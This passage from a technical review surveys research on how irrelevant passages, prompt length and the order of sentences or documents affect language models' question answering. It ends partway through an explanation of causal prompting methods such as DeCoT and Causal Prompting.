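The evidence for this is mixed. The four-example prompt did better on ordinary problems (66.3% against 60.3%) and on altered problems with two-step solutions (78.0% against 73.6%), but slightly worse on altered problems with longer solutions (69.4% against 70.8%). Since 60 of the 100 original problems need two steps, the four-example prompt was probably ahead overall. It fell clearly behind only on problems with longer solutions when both prompts included the "ignore" instruction (70.6% against 76.0%).

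Arithmetic may also be unusually easy to disrupt, because a model can use almost any stray number in a calculation, whereas a stray name has to fit the question. When Shi and colleagues tried the "ignore" instruction on questions about long football reports, which naturally contain irrelevant details, it raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points.

### Unrelated and related passages

Relatedness matters at least as much for questions about documents. In *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Oh and Thorne (2023) tested a fusion-in-decoder reader, which processes each passage separately with the question and combines them only when it writes the answer. The order of the passages doesn't affect this model's output, so position cannot explain the results.

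One study used 2,539 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The researchers took the questions that the model answered correctly when given only the passage containing the answer, then added up to four other passages. One random passage changed 0.75% of the right answers, and four changed 2.0%. The researchers also added related passages that didn't contain the answer, which they found with BM25, a search method that ranks passages by shared words. One related passage changed 8.3% of the right answers, about four times as many as four random passages did, and four related passages changed 15.9%.

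That reader was trained on search results, which included unhelpful passages. Random text may harm general-purpose models more. Lee and colleagues tested models from 2025. One random document lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on MuSiQue only from 87.3 to 85.0, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 85.0 to 74.0. A distractor written by a language model for the specific question lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score to 37.4 and gpt-oss-120b's to 64.3. In some cases, the random document did more harm than the tailored distractor. On MultihopRAG, another multi-step dataset, the random document lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 70.0 to 41.0, while the tailored distractor lowered it only to 63.3.

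Related passages also differ among themselves. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading a passage is by giving a model the question and that passage alone. They told the model to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage $p$ on question $q$ is the probability that the model answers anyway:

$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

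They then put such passages beside the one that held the answer, again using Natural Questions. A passage with an effect below 0.2 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 0.5 points, while one with an effect above 0.8 lowered it by 6.7. Across seven models, the strongly distracting passages lowered accuracy by between 5.9 and 11.5 points. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, lost 5.9 points, only 0.8 less than the 8B model, although it is almost nine times the size.

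One question in the study asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the supporting passage names it. Falcon-3-3B still answered correctly when the prompt included an extra passage about films that feature other Willie Nelson songs. It answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* when the extra passage described the popular but mistaken belief that the song first appeared there. Both extra passages contain film titles, so a film title alone was not enough to mislead the model. The harmful passage also linked a wrong title to the song in the question, even though it described that link as false.

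A better search program can make this problem worse. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were the most distracting. When a second program re-ranked the results, the irrelevant passages at the top were even more distracting. This makes sense, because an irrelevant passage has to look like an answer for both programs to rank it highly.

*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) tested five open models, keeping the number of distractors fixed and varying how similar they were to the target problem. Similar distractors lowered accuracy on maths problems, and lowered it more on analogies, where each distractor suggested a rival rule. They did not lower accuracy on chains of linked statements, because the names in the question showed which chain to follow. These chains are artificial, but they resemble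 document questions more than the maths problems do, so the result suggests that a distractor on a similar subject does little harm when the question clearly rules it out.

### How much text, and where?

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, varied length and relatedness together. They placed the passage that held the answer among enough other text to fill prompts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The other text was a repeated filler passage about grass and sky, random Wikipedia passages, or related passages that BM25 had found and a second model had checked for the answer. They shuffled the passages and tested 200 questions in each setting. These are the accuracies of Llama-3.1-8B when all the added text was of one kind:

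| Dataset | Prompt length (tokens) | Filler (%) | Random passages (%) | Related passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 4,000 | 89.0 | 88.5 | 82.5 |
| Natural Questions | 128,000 | 87.0 | 82.5 | 62.0 |
| HotpotQA | 4,000 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 67.0 |
| HotpotQA | 128,000 | 70.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 |

(Gao and colleagues give two results for 4,000 tokens of related passages on Natural Questions, 82.5 and 85.0, so differences of two or three points mean little.)

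On Natural Questions, making the prompt 32 times as long lowered the score by 2 points when the added text was filler and by about 20 when it was related passages. Length mattered mainly because it made room for more distractors. On HotpotQA, even filler lowered the score by 16.5 points, and in the longest prompts random passages did as much harm as related ones. Random text can therefore do harm when the prompt is long and the question takes several steps.

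The paper's title refers to how quickly accuracy falls. In the longest Natural Questions prompts, which had 128,000 tokens, replacing a tenth of the filler (roughly 100 passages) with related passages lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 72.5%. Replacing the rest lowered it only to 62.0%. In the 4,000-token prompts, a tenth is about three passages, and replacing them did not lower accuracy on Natural Questions but lowered it by 9 points on HotpotQA. A percentage such as the 10% of irrelevant text in the SciQ test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the documents were.

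In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether length does harm even when nothing in the added text is distracting. They used arithmetic, exam questions and coding, and put the information needed for a problem first, then filler, then the question. To check that the model could still find the information, they separately asked it to recite the problem word for word. With essays as filler and 30,000 tokens in all, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

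They then replaced the essays with blank space. With 30,000 blank tokens, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still lost at least 7 points on every task. Moving the information next to the question did not prevent the loss, which reached 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

Larger commercial models were steadier. With the same amount of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on the exam questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on GSM8K. The results for Claude are unreliable because the table gives identical figures for two different tasks. None of these tasks involves answering from a set of documents, but Gao and colleagues found a similar effect in that setting. Shortening a prompt raised accuracy even when the share of related passages stayed the same.

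There is less evidence about the effect of position. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a small model called nanochat was most accurate when the passage with the answer was next to the question, and least accurate when it was between distractors. Moving a distractor in such a test also moves the evidence, so the result can't separate the effect of the distractor's position from that of the evidence's position.

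### Testing the explanations

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why irrelevant text does harm: it supplies a competing answer, it draws the model's attention away from the evidence, and it shortens the model's reasoning. More than one may apply to the same prompt.

The Willie Nelson example supports the idea that irrelevant content does harm by offering a competing answer, and so do Amiraz and colleagues' averages. They had a language model write four kinds of irrelevant passage. On average, passages on a related topic were the least distracting, and passages that offered a wrong answer in tentative language, such as "may have been", were the most distracting. Made-up words offer no competing answer, which may be why they barely changed GPT-5.5's average score in Zhang and colleagues' test. But a competing answer cannot explain the harm from blank space.

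The attention explanation starts from how these models work. As a model generates each word, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights always add up to one, so added text can take weight from the evidence. The model calculates the weights by raising $e$ to the power of a raw score for each token, which turns modest differences in score into large differences in weight. A simplified version of Gao and colleagues' formula for the share of attention on the answer passage is

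$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{1 + n\left[(1-p)\,e^{-\Delta_e} + p\,e^{-\Delta_h}\right]}$$

where $n$ is the number of distractor tokens per token of the answer passage, and $p$ is the fraction of them in related passages. $\Delta_e$ and $\Delta_h$ are the amounts by which the answer passage outscores filler and related passages.

In the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that contribute most to locating information, Gao and colleagues measured a $\Delta_e$ of about 7 to 10 and a $\Delta_h$ of about 2 to 3. If they are 8 and 2.5, and $n$ is 1,000 (about right for a 128,000-token prompt), the answer passage gets 75% of the attention when all the distractors are filler, 11% when a tenth are related passages, and 1% when all are. Attention drops steeply at first, as accuracy did, but accuracy fell much less overall, from 87.0% to 62.0%. A model can evidently answer many questions with very little attention on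 the right passage.

Other evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational. Lee and colleagues found that models gave distractors disproportionate attention, especially when they answered wrongly. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) identifies attention components, which it calls intrusion heads, whose attention to irrelevant text coincides with weaker support for the right answer. Gao and colleagues intervened directly, sharpening the attention weights so that the highest-scoring passage gained a larger share, but accuracy fell. That does not refute the explanation, because the model had not been trained with sharpened weights and the change may have disrupted it in other ways.

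In the most decisive test, Du and colleagues blocked all attention to the filler. The model could then attend only to the information and the question, as in a short prompt, but these were 30,000 tokens apart. Llama's accuracy still fell from 86.1% to 66.5% on GSM8K and from 62.8% to 41.7% on the exam questions. Neither a competing answer in the filler nor attention lost to it can explain this drop. Du and colleagues suggest that training leaves models poorly prepared for such distances.

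Shorter reasoning is the newest of the three explanations. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad maths problems. All five models they tested wrote less reasoning and solved fewer problems:

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone (%) | Accuracy, with Shakespeare (%) | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, with Shakespeare |
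|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

When the prompt contains irrelevant text, the models mostly cut the checking they do after a first answer. On easier maths problems, Qwen3-32B used 12% fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer, but its reasoning after that was 36% shorter. To test whether the irrelevant text caused this directly, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. The model stopped within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without irrelevant text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. The reasoning before the cut was identical, so the difference came from the prompt.

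It is less clear that the shorter reasoning causes the lost accuracy. On coding problems, gpt-oss-120b wrote a third less reasoning, but its accuracy fell only from 89% to 88%. Rodionov and colleagues also trained a small model, Olmo-3-7B, on examples with irrelevant text until such text barely shortened its reasoning. Adding irrelevant text still lowered its accuracy on maths problems by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before the training, so restoring the length of the reasoning recovered only a small part of the loss.

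Prompting the models to check their work gave a similar result. When Rodionov and colleagues added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the reasoning and removed the Shakespeare, Gemma recovered most of its loss, reaching 71.8%. Qwen3.5-27B reached 69.3%, still 5 points below its normal score.

Shorter reasoning is also a poor explanation for the harm from related passages. Lee and colleagues found that distractors more similar to the question made models reason for longer while their accuracy fell. A model may spend many steps working through a plausible passage, whereas it can quickly dismiss unrelated text such as Shakespeare. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced the plays with mathematical proofs, which were more relevant to the problems, accuracy barely changed and reasoning became slightly shorter. But the proofs probably didn't suggest wrong answers, and none of their tests used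 questions about documents.

Length probably doesn't explain the drop on SciQ, because Zhao and colleagues added only about a sentence to a short passage. With LLaMA-3-8B, CoT lost 6.5 points of exact match. That is close to the 6.7 points that Llama-3.1-8B lost from strongly distracting passages, and far from the 0.5 it lost from weakly distracting ones, so the injected text may often have suggested a wrong answer. The comparison is rough because Amiraz and colleagues, who tested Llama-3.1-8B, accepted any response that contained the right answer, while exact match also penalises extra words. Extra words alone would lower F1 less than exact match, but CoT's F1 fell by 7.2 points, so at least some answers probably became wrong.

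## When does the order of sentences or documents matter?

Sentence order matters when a sentence depends on its neighbours for its meaning. Passage order matters less on average, because most passages make sense by themselves, but it can still change the answer to a particular question. Shuffling retrieved passages usually lowers average scores by a few points at most, whereas moving the passage that contains the answer has lowered them by more than 20 points.

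### Shuffled sentences

In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) ran an early test on BERT, a small model that answers by picking out a stretch of the supplied text. They fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy on each of five datasets, then shuffled all the sentences in the test passages.

| Dataset | Average passage length (words) | Original F1 | Shuffled F1 | Drop |
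|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 120 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 5.1 |
| TriviaQA | 746 | 58.7 | 38.7 | 20.0 |
| Natural Questions | 96 | 73.5 | 64.5 | 9.0 |
| QuAC | 395 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 0.9 |
| NewsQA | 709 | 60.1 | 48.2 | 11.9 |

One SQuAD question asks who the Norse leader was. If a single sentence says it was Rollo, a model can find the answer wherever that sentence appears in the passage. Shuffling hurts accuracy when the answer depends on a link between sentences, as in the Malfunkshun example.

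Performance dropped most on TriviaQA and NewsQA, which have the longest passages. BERT's 384-token window may have made this worse, because shuffling a long article can move two related sentences into different windows. But length doesn't explain everything, since performance dropped more on Natural Questions, which has the shortest passages, than on SQuAD.

A small drop may also mean that the questions are easy. When Sen and Saffari removed the question, the SQuAD model still scored 49.5, mainly because SQuAD 2.0 includes unanswerable questions and the model did better at recognising those. Shuffling doesn't make these questions answerable. They also replaced the correct answers in 90% of the answerable training examples with random text. The resulting model still scored 32.1 on answerable questions, compared with 78.5 after normal training, so some of them need very little understanding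 of the passage. QuAC's tiny drop is uninformative because the model got most of the questions wrong even before shuffling. Those questions come from conversations, which Sen and Saffari left out.

In *ETRACER*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a task that depends more on how sentences relate to each other. Their model compares a chatbot's response with its sources and labels each source sentence as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to a given response sentence. F1 here measures precision and recall over these labels, not over words. Shuffling the source sentences lowered F1 for contradictions from 89.2 to an average of 70.4 across three random orders, a relative loss of 21.1%. The three scores ranged from 68.5 to 71.5, so the loss did not come from one unlucky shuffle. F1 for supporting sentences fell much less, from 75.6 to 70.4.

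Chu and colleagues also trained a version that judges each pair of sentences in isolation, so order can't affect it. It scored 70.0 on contradictions. Shuffling therefore removed all the benefit of processing the sentences together.

Two features of the test probably enlarged the effect. During training, Chu and colleagues varied the order of documents but kept the sentences within each document in order, so fully shuffled sentences were unfamiliar to the model. Also, annotators wrote about 97% of the dataset's contradictions as short, separate paragraphs, so in the original order, one contradicting sentence is a clue that its neighbours contradict the response too. The model did find 18 of 24 naturally occurring contradictions, so it had learned more than this clue, but Chu and colleagues don't report how it did on those when the sentences were shuffled.

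### The position of the evidence

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of passage order. It tested models on 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, giving them 10, 20 or 30 passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. It varied the position of that passage while keeping the others in order of relevance.

Accuracy was highest when the answer was near the beginning or end of the input and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of questions correctly when given only the passage containing the answer, and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it was less accurate than with no passages.

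Later tests found different effects of position. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best when the answer was near the end. In long prompts, they often did better when the answer was in the middle than when it was at the start.

In short prompts, the beginning can be the safest place for the evidence. *Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama-3-8B five passages totalling under 1,000 tokens, fixed the position of the passage containing the answer and reordered the rest. The paper reports that reordering produced a wrong answer in 50.8% of cases when the evidence came first and 84.4% when it came last. It is unclear whether these cases include questions that the model gets wrong in every order, so the figures are more useful for comparing positions than for estimating how often order alone changes an answer.

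Models' weakness at using information in the middle of a long context comes at least partly from training. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes training Mistral-7B further on questions about short segments within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, to teach the model that the answer can appear anywhere. This training greatly reduced the weakness.

### Distance and the order of the reasoning

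When a question needs several passages, their order and the distance between them may matter too. Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) studied both on MuSiQue in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*.

They first arranged the evidence in the order of the reasoning, which they call forward, and then in reverse. For the question about Namibia's presidents, forward order puts the passage naming Sam Nujoma as first president before the one about his successor. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model:

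| Set-up | Backward (%) | Original order (%) | Forward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 26.8 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| CoT | 34.2 | 36.2 | 38.3 |
| Fine-tuned on MuSiQue | 55.7 | 58.1 | 59.5 |
| Fine-tuned, with two-way attention | 61.5 | 63.0 | 63.3 |

Putting the evidence in forward or backward order changed accuracy by no more than about two points in eight Qwen and Llama models without fine-tuning, and some models did slightly better with backward order. After fine-tuning, all eight did best with forward order and worst with backward order, with gaps of 2.7 to 8.1 points. The training examples had no such ordering, so the models did not simply learn to expect forward order.

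The order of the evidence may not affect models that often skip the reasoning. Huang and colleagues removed the first passage in the chain and looked at two-step questions whose first step Qwen2.5-7B could not answer from memory. With answer-only prompting, accuracy fell only from 26.0% to 20.8%, so most of the right answers did not depend on that passage. With CoT, it fell from 40.3% to 14.8%. CoT also made Qwen2.5-7B more sensitive to the order of the evidence. The gap between forward and backward order was about 4 points with CoT and 2.5 with answer-only prompting.

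To study distance, Huang and colleagues put the final piece of evidence at the end of the prompt and inserted up to five distractors between each pair of evidence passages. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B generally became less accurate as the gaps grew. Fine-tuned versions were less affected. Huang and colleagues note that *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) also found losses when related information was further apart. In their own test, though, widening the gaps also moved the earlier evidence further from the end of the prompt, and these models are biased toward that position. Some of the apparent effect of distance may therefore be due to position.

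Order matters far more in long chains of logic. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could prove a conclusion from made-up rules such as "If fum, then wozz." On puzzles with 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo succeeded 96.5% of the time when the rules followed the order of the proof, and between 76.0% and 84.5% of the time in four other arrangements. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 30.0% to 2.0% or less. The models tended to apply rules in the order given, and when the next rule didn't yet apply, they often invented a fact to make it apply.

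Chen and colleagues also rewrote 220 school maths problems with the sentences in a different order. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, spends half of the "remaining" bills after getting home, triples what is left and changes it all into $5 bills. The fact that he lost 10 bills on the way home appears only after these steps. The correct answer is 240 $5 bills, because he lost the 10 bills before he spent any, but one model subtracted them at the end and answered 290.

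GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0% on the rewritten problems, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. These drops probably overstate the effect of an ordinary reordering. To speed up the rewriting, Chen and colleagues had a program try different orders until a model failed, then used that order if it preserved the answer.

### Why order affects a left-to-right model

Most current language models process text from left to right. A rule called the causal mask lets each token use information from earlier tokens but not later ones.

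Suppose the Namibia prompt puts the passage about Nujoma's successor before the passage that names Nujoma as first president. The model processes the successor passage without any information from the later one, and it can't go back and revise what it computed. In forward order, it already has the fact that Nujoma was first president when it reaches the successor passage. The model can draw on both passages when it writes the answer in either order, but backward order leaves more of the work of connecting them until then.

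If the question comes after the documents, as in Li and colleagues' template, the model can't use it when processing the passages. Liu and colleagues put the question both before and after the context. This made models almost perfect at looking up a value in a long list, but barely changed how the position of the relevant document affected question answering.

The causal mask is therefore only part of the explanation. *Stable-RAG* (Zhang et al.) describes two other known tendencies: models give too much attention to the first few tokens, and common methods of encoding position favour recent tokens. Together, these could make models perform well when the evidence is at either end of the input and poorly when it is in the middle.

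Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the attention mask by letting the prompt's tokens attend to each other in both directions, then fine-tuning the models on the same data as before. Accuracy rose and the gap between forward and backward order narrowed for all eight models. But two-way attention does not remove sensitivity to order, because the model still receives each token's position. The 3-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5, which was built with two-way attention over the prompt, scored 49.5% with forward order and 44.9% with backward order. The contradiction detector that Chu and colleagues tested with shuffled input also has two-way attention.

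A remedy that takes less computation is to repeat the documents, as *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes. If the evidence appears in the order B, A, two copies give B, A, B, A, which contains A followed by B. Two copies are enough for any pair of passages, but a chain of four could need four copies to guarantee the right sequence, and each copy makes the prompt longer.

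### Order in real search results

Tests that place the evidence by hand show how order can affect answers, but not how often it matters in practice. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary search results instead, with 500 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASQA (whose answers draw on several sources). Two search programs retrieved 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 Wikipedia passages for each question. Eleven models received the passages in ranked order, in reverse and in one random order.

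A language model judged whether each answer matched the reference, so these results are not exact match or F1 scores. Let $f(q,k,o)$ be the judged correctness of the answer to question $q$ with $k$ passages in order $o$, from 0 for wrong to 1 for right, and let $f(q,0)$ be the correctness with no passages. Cao and colleagues define three measures, each averaged over all the relevant cases:

- The no-degradation rate is the share of cases where $f(q,k,o) \ge f(q,0)$, meaning that the documents did no harm.
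- Retrieval size robustness is the share of cases where the answer is at least as good as it was with every smaller number of passages.
- Retrieval order robustness is the average of $1 - 2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $f(q,k,o)$ across the three orders.

Every model scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Average accuracy was similar in all three orders. GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the ranked order, while the other models did best with the reverse order, which puts the top-ranked passage next to the question.

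Cao and colleagues conclude that people using these systems need not worry much about order. That is reasonable for average accuracy, but a model with a high order-robustness score still gives many unstable answers. If each answer is either right or wrong, a question that the model gets right in one or two of the three orders has a standard deviation of 0.47 and contributes about 0.06 to the average robustness score, while every other question contributes 1. A score of 90% therefore means order changed whether the answer was right for about 11% of questions, and a score of 80% means about 21%.

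The measure also counts a model as perfectly robust on a question it gets wrong in every order. The no-degradation rate has a similar weakness, since adding documents can't worsen an answer that was already wrong. This helps explain why some larger models scored lower than smaller ones. Mistral Large answered many questions correctly without documents, and its performance dropped on about 14% of questions when documents were added.

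When Cao and colleagues picked the best answer from the three orders for each question, accuracy rose well above that of any single order. No prompt can do this in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer, but the gain shows that the best order varies by question.

They also had the model draft an answer from memory, then added the draft to the prompt with the documents. This made results more robust but tended to limit the highest accuracy the model could reach. Having the model select the relevant passages first did not improve robustness.

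*Stable-RAG* reports similar averages for smaller sets of passages. Zhang and colleagues compared seven versions of Llama-3-8B, most trained to cope with poor search results or unhelpful passage positions. Shuffling five ranked passages lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 5.7 points across three datasets. The version with ordinary fine-tuning had the largest loss, on Natural Questions. Their own method, which trains the model to give the same correct answer when the passages are reordered, lost 0.3 to 1.4 points.

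The original order in these tests is informative because the search program puts the best match first, and shuffling usually moves it. Even so, no version's accuracy changed by more than 5.7 points, which is further reason to doubt that order alone caused the 12-point rises on Li and colleagues' shuffled HotpotQA.

### Designs that ignore passage order

Some systems are designed so that passage order cannot affect the answer. Fusion-in-decoder, the design that Oh and Thorne tested, does this by processing each passage separately. It needs a special architecture and its own training, and no passage can inform the processing of another. For the Namibia question, the model would process the passage about Nujoma's successor without the information that Nujoma was the first president, and would have to connect the two facts while generating the answer.

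Set-Based Prompting, from McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, achieves the same independence in an existing left-to-right model. It relies on a property of attention, which computes a weighted sum for each token:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is the mask, which is 1 if token $i$ can use information from token $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ sets how much token $j$ counts, and $v_j$ is the information it supplies. Reordering the terms of a sum doesn't change it, so token order can matter only through the mask and the position numbers, which affect $\alpha_{ij}$ and $v_j$.

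Set-Based Prompting restarts the position numbers at the same value for every passage and changes the attention mask so that tokens in one passage can't draw on tokens in another. Text after the passages, such as the question, can still draw on all of them. Swapping two passages doesn't change the calculation, so the model gives exactly the same output.

This guarantee fails if the prompt numbers the passages, because the numbers reveal an order. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use it. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had to write separate code for each model family.

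Removing order information can also reduce accuracy, because the model never saw repeated position numbers in training. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues treated the answer options in multiple-choice questions as an unordered set, accuracy mostly stayed within the range that ordinary reordering produces. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Llama 3 did about as badly as with its worst ordering. They also repeated Liu and colleagues' test with ten documents. Accuracy was best when they removed only some of the order information, which gives up part of the guarantee that order won't affect the answer.

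Fine-tuning can help adapt a model to the unusual input format of Set-Based Prompting. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) found that it significantly improved accuracy with this method. But they too used multiple-choice questions, which rarely require a model to combine information from different options.

Processing passages separately could reduce accuracy more on questions that need several of them. The closest measurement compares Chu and colleagues' two detectors, which share a base model. The version that judged each pair of sentences in isolation was unaffected by shuffling, but it scored 3 points lower on supporting sentences and 19 points lower on contradictions than the version that read everything together in the original order. It also had to run about 73 times for each response instead of once.

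## How do causal prompting methods choose an answer, and does that make them stable?

Causal prompting methods sample several lines of reasoning and test them before choosing an answer. DeCoT and CFD-Prompting change names in the documents and favour answers that change as a result. CP and ACPS have the model correct its own reasoning and then take a weighted vote. These tests could plausibly reduce the effect of irrelevant text. But nobody has measured their effect on altered documents separately from the effect of extra sampling, and the causal theory behind them does not hold as the papers apply it.

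### Confounding and the front door

A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them occur together even if neither affects the other. Suppose a hidden trait makes people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Smokers would then have more lung cancer even if smoking were harmless. Statisticians write P(cancer | smoking) for the rate among people who happen to smoke, and P(cancer | do(smoking)) for the rate if someone made everybody smoke.

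When nobody can measure the trait, a mediator may help. A mediator is a step between cause and effect, as tar in the lungs is between smoking and cancer. Front-door adjustment, a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, estimates how smoking affects tar and how tar affects cancer, then combines the two estimates. It requires that smoking causes cancer only through tar, that no hidden factor causes both smoking and tar, and that any other link between tar and cancer runs through smoking habits.

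Suppose half the population smokes, and tar builds up in 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. These are invented cancer rates:

| | With tar | Without tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 20% | 15% |
| Non-smokers | 10% | 5% |

Overall, 19.5% of smokers and 5.5% of non-smokers get cancer, a gap of 14 points. Averaging each column over smokers and non-smokers isolates the effect of tar, and gives cancer rates of 15% with tar and 10% without. If everybody smoked, 90% would have tar, and the cancer rate would be 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 10%, or 14.5%. If nobody smoked, it would be 10.5%. Smoking therefore adds 4 points, and the hidden trait accounts for the other 10.

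Causal prompting applies this reasoning to a language model. The question $Q$ takes the place of smoking, the chain of thought $C$ takes the place of tar, and the answer $A$ takes the place of cancer. The hidden confounder $U$ is the model's "internal bias", meaning associations from its training. In the *Hairspray* example, a strong association between the musical and its lead actress might favour "Jaret". The front-door formula has two steps. The first finds the effect of a chain $c$ on the answer by averaging over all questions $q'$, just as the example averaged over smokers and non-smokers:

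$$g_A(c) = \sum_{q'} P(q')\,P(A \mid q', c)$$

The second step weights each chain by how often the question leads to it:

$$P(A \mid do(Q)) = \sum_{c} g_A(c)\,P(c \mid Q)$$

Nobody can compute $g_A(c)$ for a language model, because a chain of thought, such as one about the cast of *Hairspray*, makes sense for only one question. Each method replaces $g_A(c)$ with something easier to measure.

### DeCoT: editing the documents

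*DeCoT* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method with a HotpotQA question about where a heavy metal band formed. The band had collaborated with the hip-hop group Onyx on "Judgment Night". The documents show that it was Biohazard, from Brooklyn, but they also mention Kekal, a heavy metal band from Jakarta. GPT-3.5 wrote two reasoning chains that both identified Biohazard. One then stated that Biohazard formed in Brooklyn, but the other used the sentence about Kekal and answered "Jakarta".

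DeCoT distinguishes the two chains by editing the documents. If it changes Biohazard's place of formation to Chicago, the first chain's answer becomes "Chicago". If it instead attributes the collaboration to Acrassicauda, a band from Iraq, that answer becomes "Iraq". The second chain's answer stays "Jakarta" after both edits. DeCoT therefore prefers the first chain, whose original answer was "Brooklyn".

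The full procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes five chains of thought.
2. The model lists the five names that appear most often in the documents and suggests three substitutes for each. Swapping in one substitute at a time gives 15 counterfactual contexts.
3. For each chain, DeCoT measures how far the model's confidence in its answer falls when a counterfactual context replaces the original documents.
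4. DeCoT favours chains with a large average fall and takes its answer from the chain it selects.

If $E$ is the original documents and $E^*$ a counterfactual context, the average causal effect of chain $C_i$ is

$$\text{ACE}(C_i) = \text{average over } E^* \text{ of } \left[\,p(A \mid E, Q, C_i) - p(A \mid E^*, Q, C_i)\,\right]$$

A swap that lowers confidence in "Brooklyn" from 0.9 to 0.1 contributes 0.8. A swap that leaves confidence in "Jakarta" at 0.9 contributes nothing.

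It is unclear how strongly DeCoT favours the better chain, because Wu and colleagues describe two ways of choosing one. The published formula multiplies each chain's effect by its probability, converts the results into probabilities with a softmax, and uses those to draw a chain at random. With two equally likely chains and average effects of 0.8 and 0, it would pick the better one only about 60% of the time. Wu and colleagues also describe using the chain with the largest effect, which would always pick the better one.

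The test also depends on which names DeCoT swaps. Both swaps in the example changed the real evidence. If DeCoT had instead changed Kekal's home city to Manila, the "Jakarta" answer would probably have changed too. If an answer changes when the documents change, the model took it from the documents, but it may have used the wrong sentence.

DeCoT might therefore cope well with a small injection. Names in a single added sentence are unlikely to be among the five most frequent, so a wrong answer from that sentence would not respond to the swaps. A wrong answer from a longer distractor that keeps repeating a name could pass the test.

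### Causal Prompting: correcting each cluster

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting*, leave the documents alone and change the worked examples in the prompt. CP works as follows:

1. The model writes 40 chains of thought.
2. A small encoder model turns each chain into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A clustering program uses these to sort the chains into eight groups, and the chain nearest the centre of each group represents it.
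3. For each representative, CP finds a training question with a similar faulty chain. It shows the model the faulty chain and a corrected one, then asks it to improve the representative in the same way. The model does this ten times per cluster.
4. CP takes a weighted vote over the 80 resulting answers.

If cluster $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $m$ original chains, the score of answer $A$ is

$$\text{score}(A) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{m} \times \left(\text{share of cluster } k\text{'s new answers that are } A\right)$$

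Suppose the 40 chains for the *Hairspray* question fall into three clusters, and that re-prompting produces these results:

| Cluster | Original answer | Chains | Weight | New answers that are "Marie" | Contribution to "Marie" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jaret | 22 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.220 |
| 2 | Marie | 10 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| 3 | Marie | 8 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.180 |

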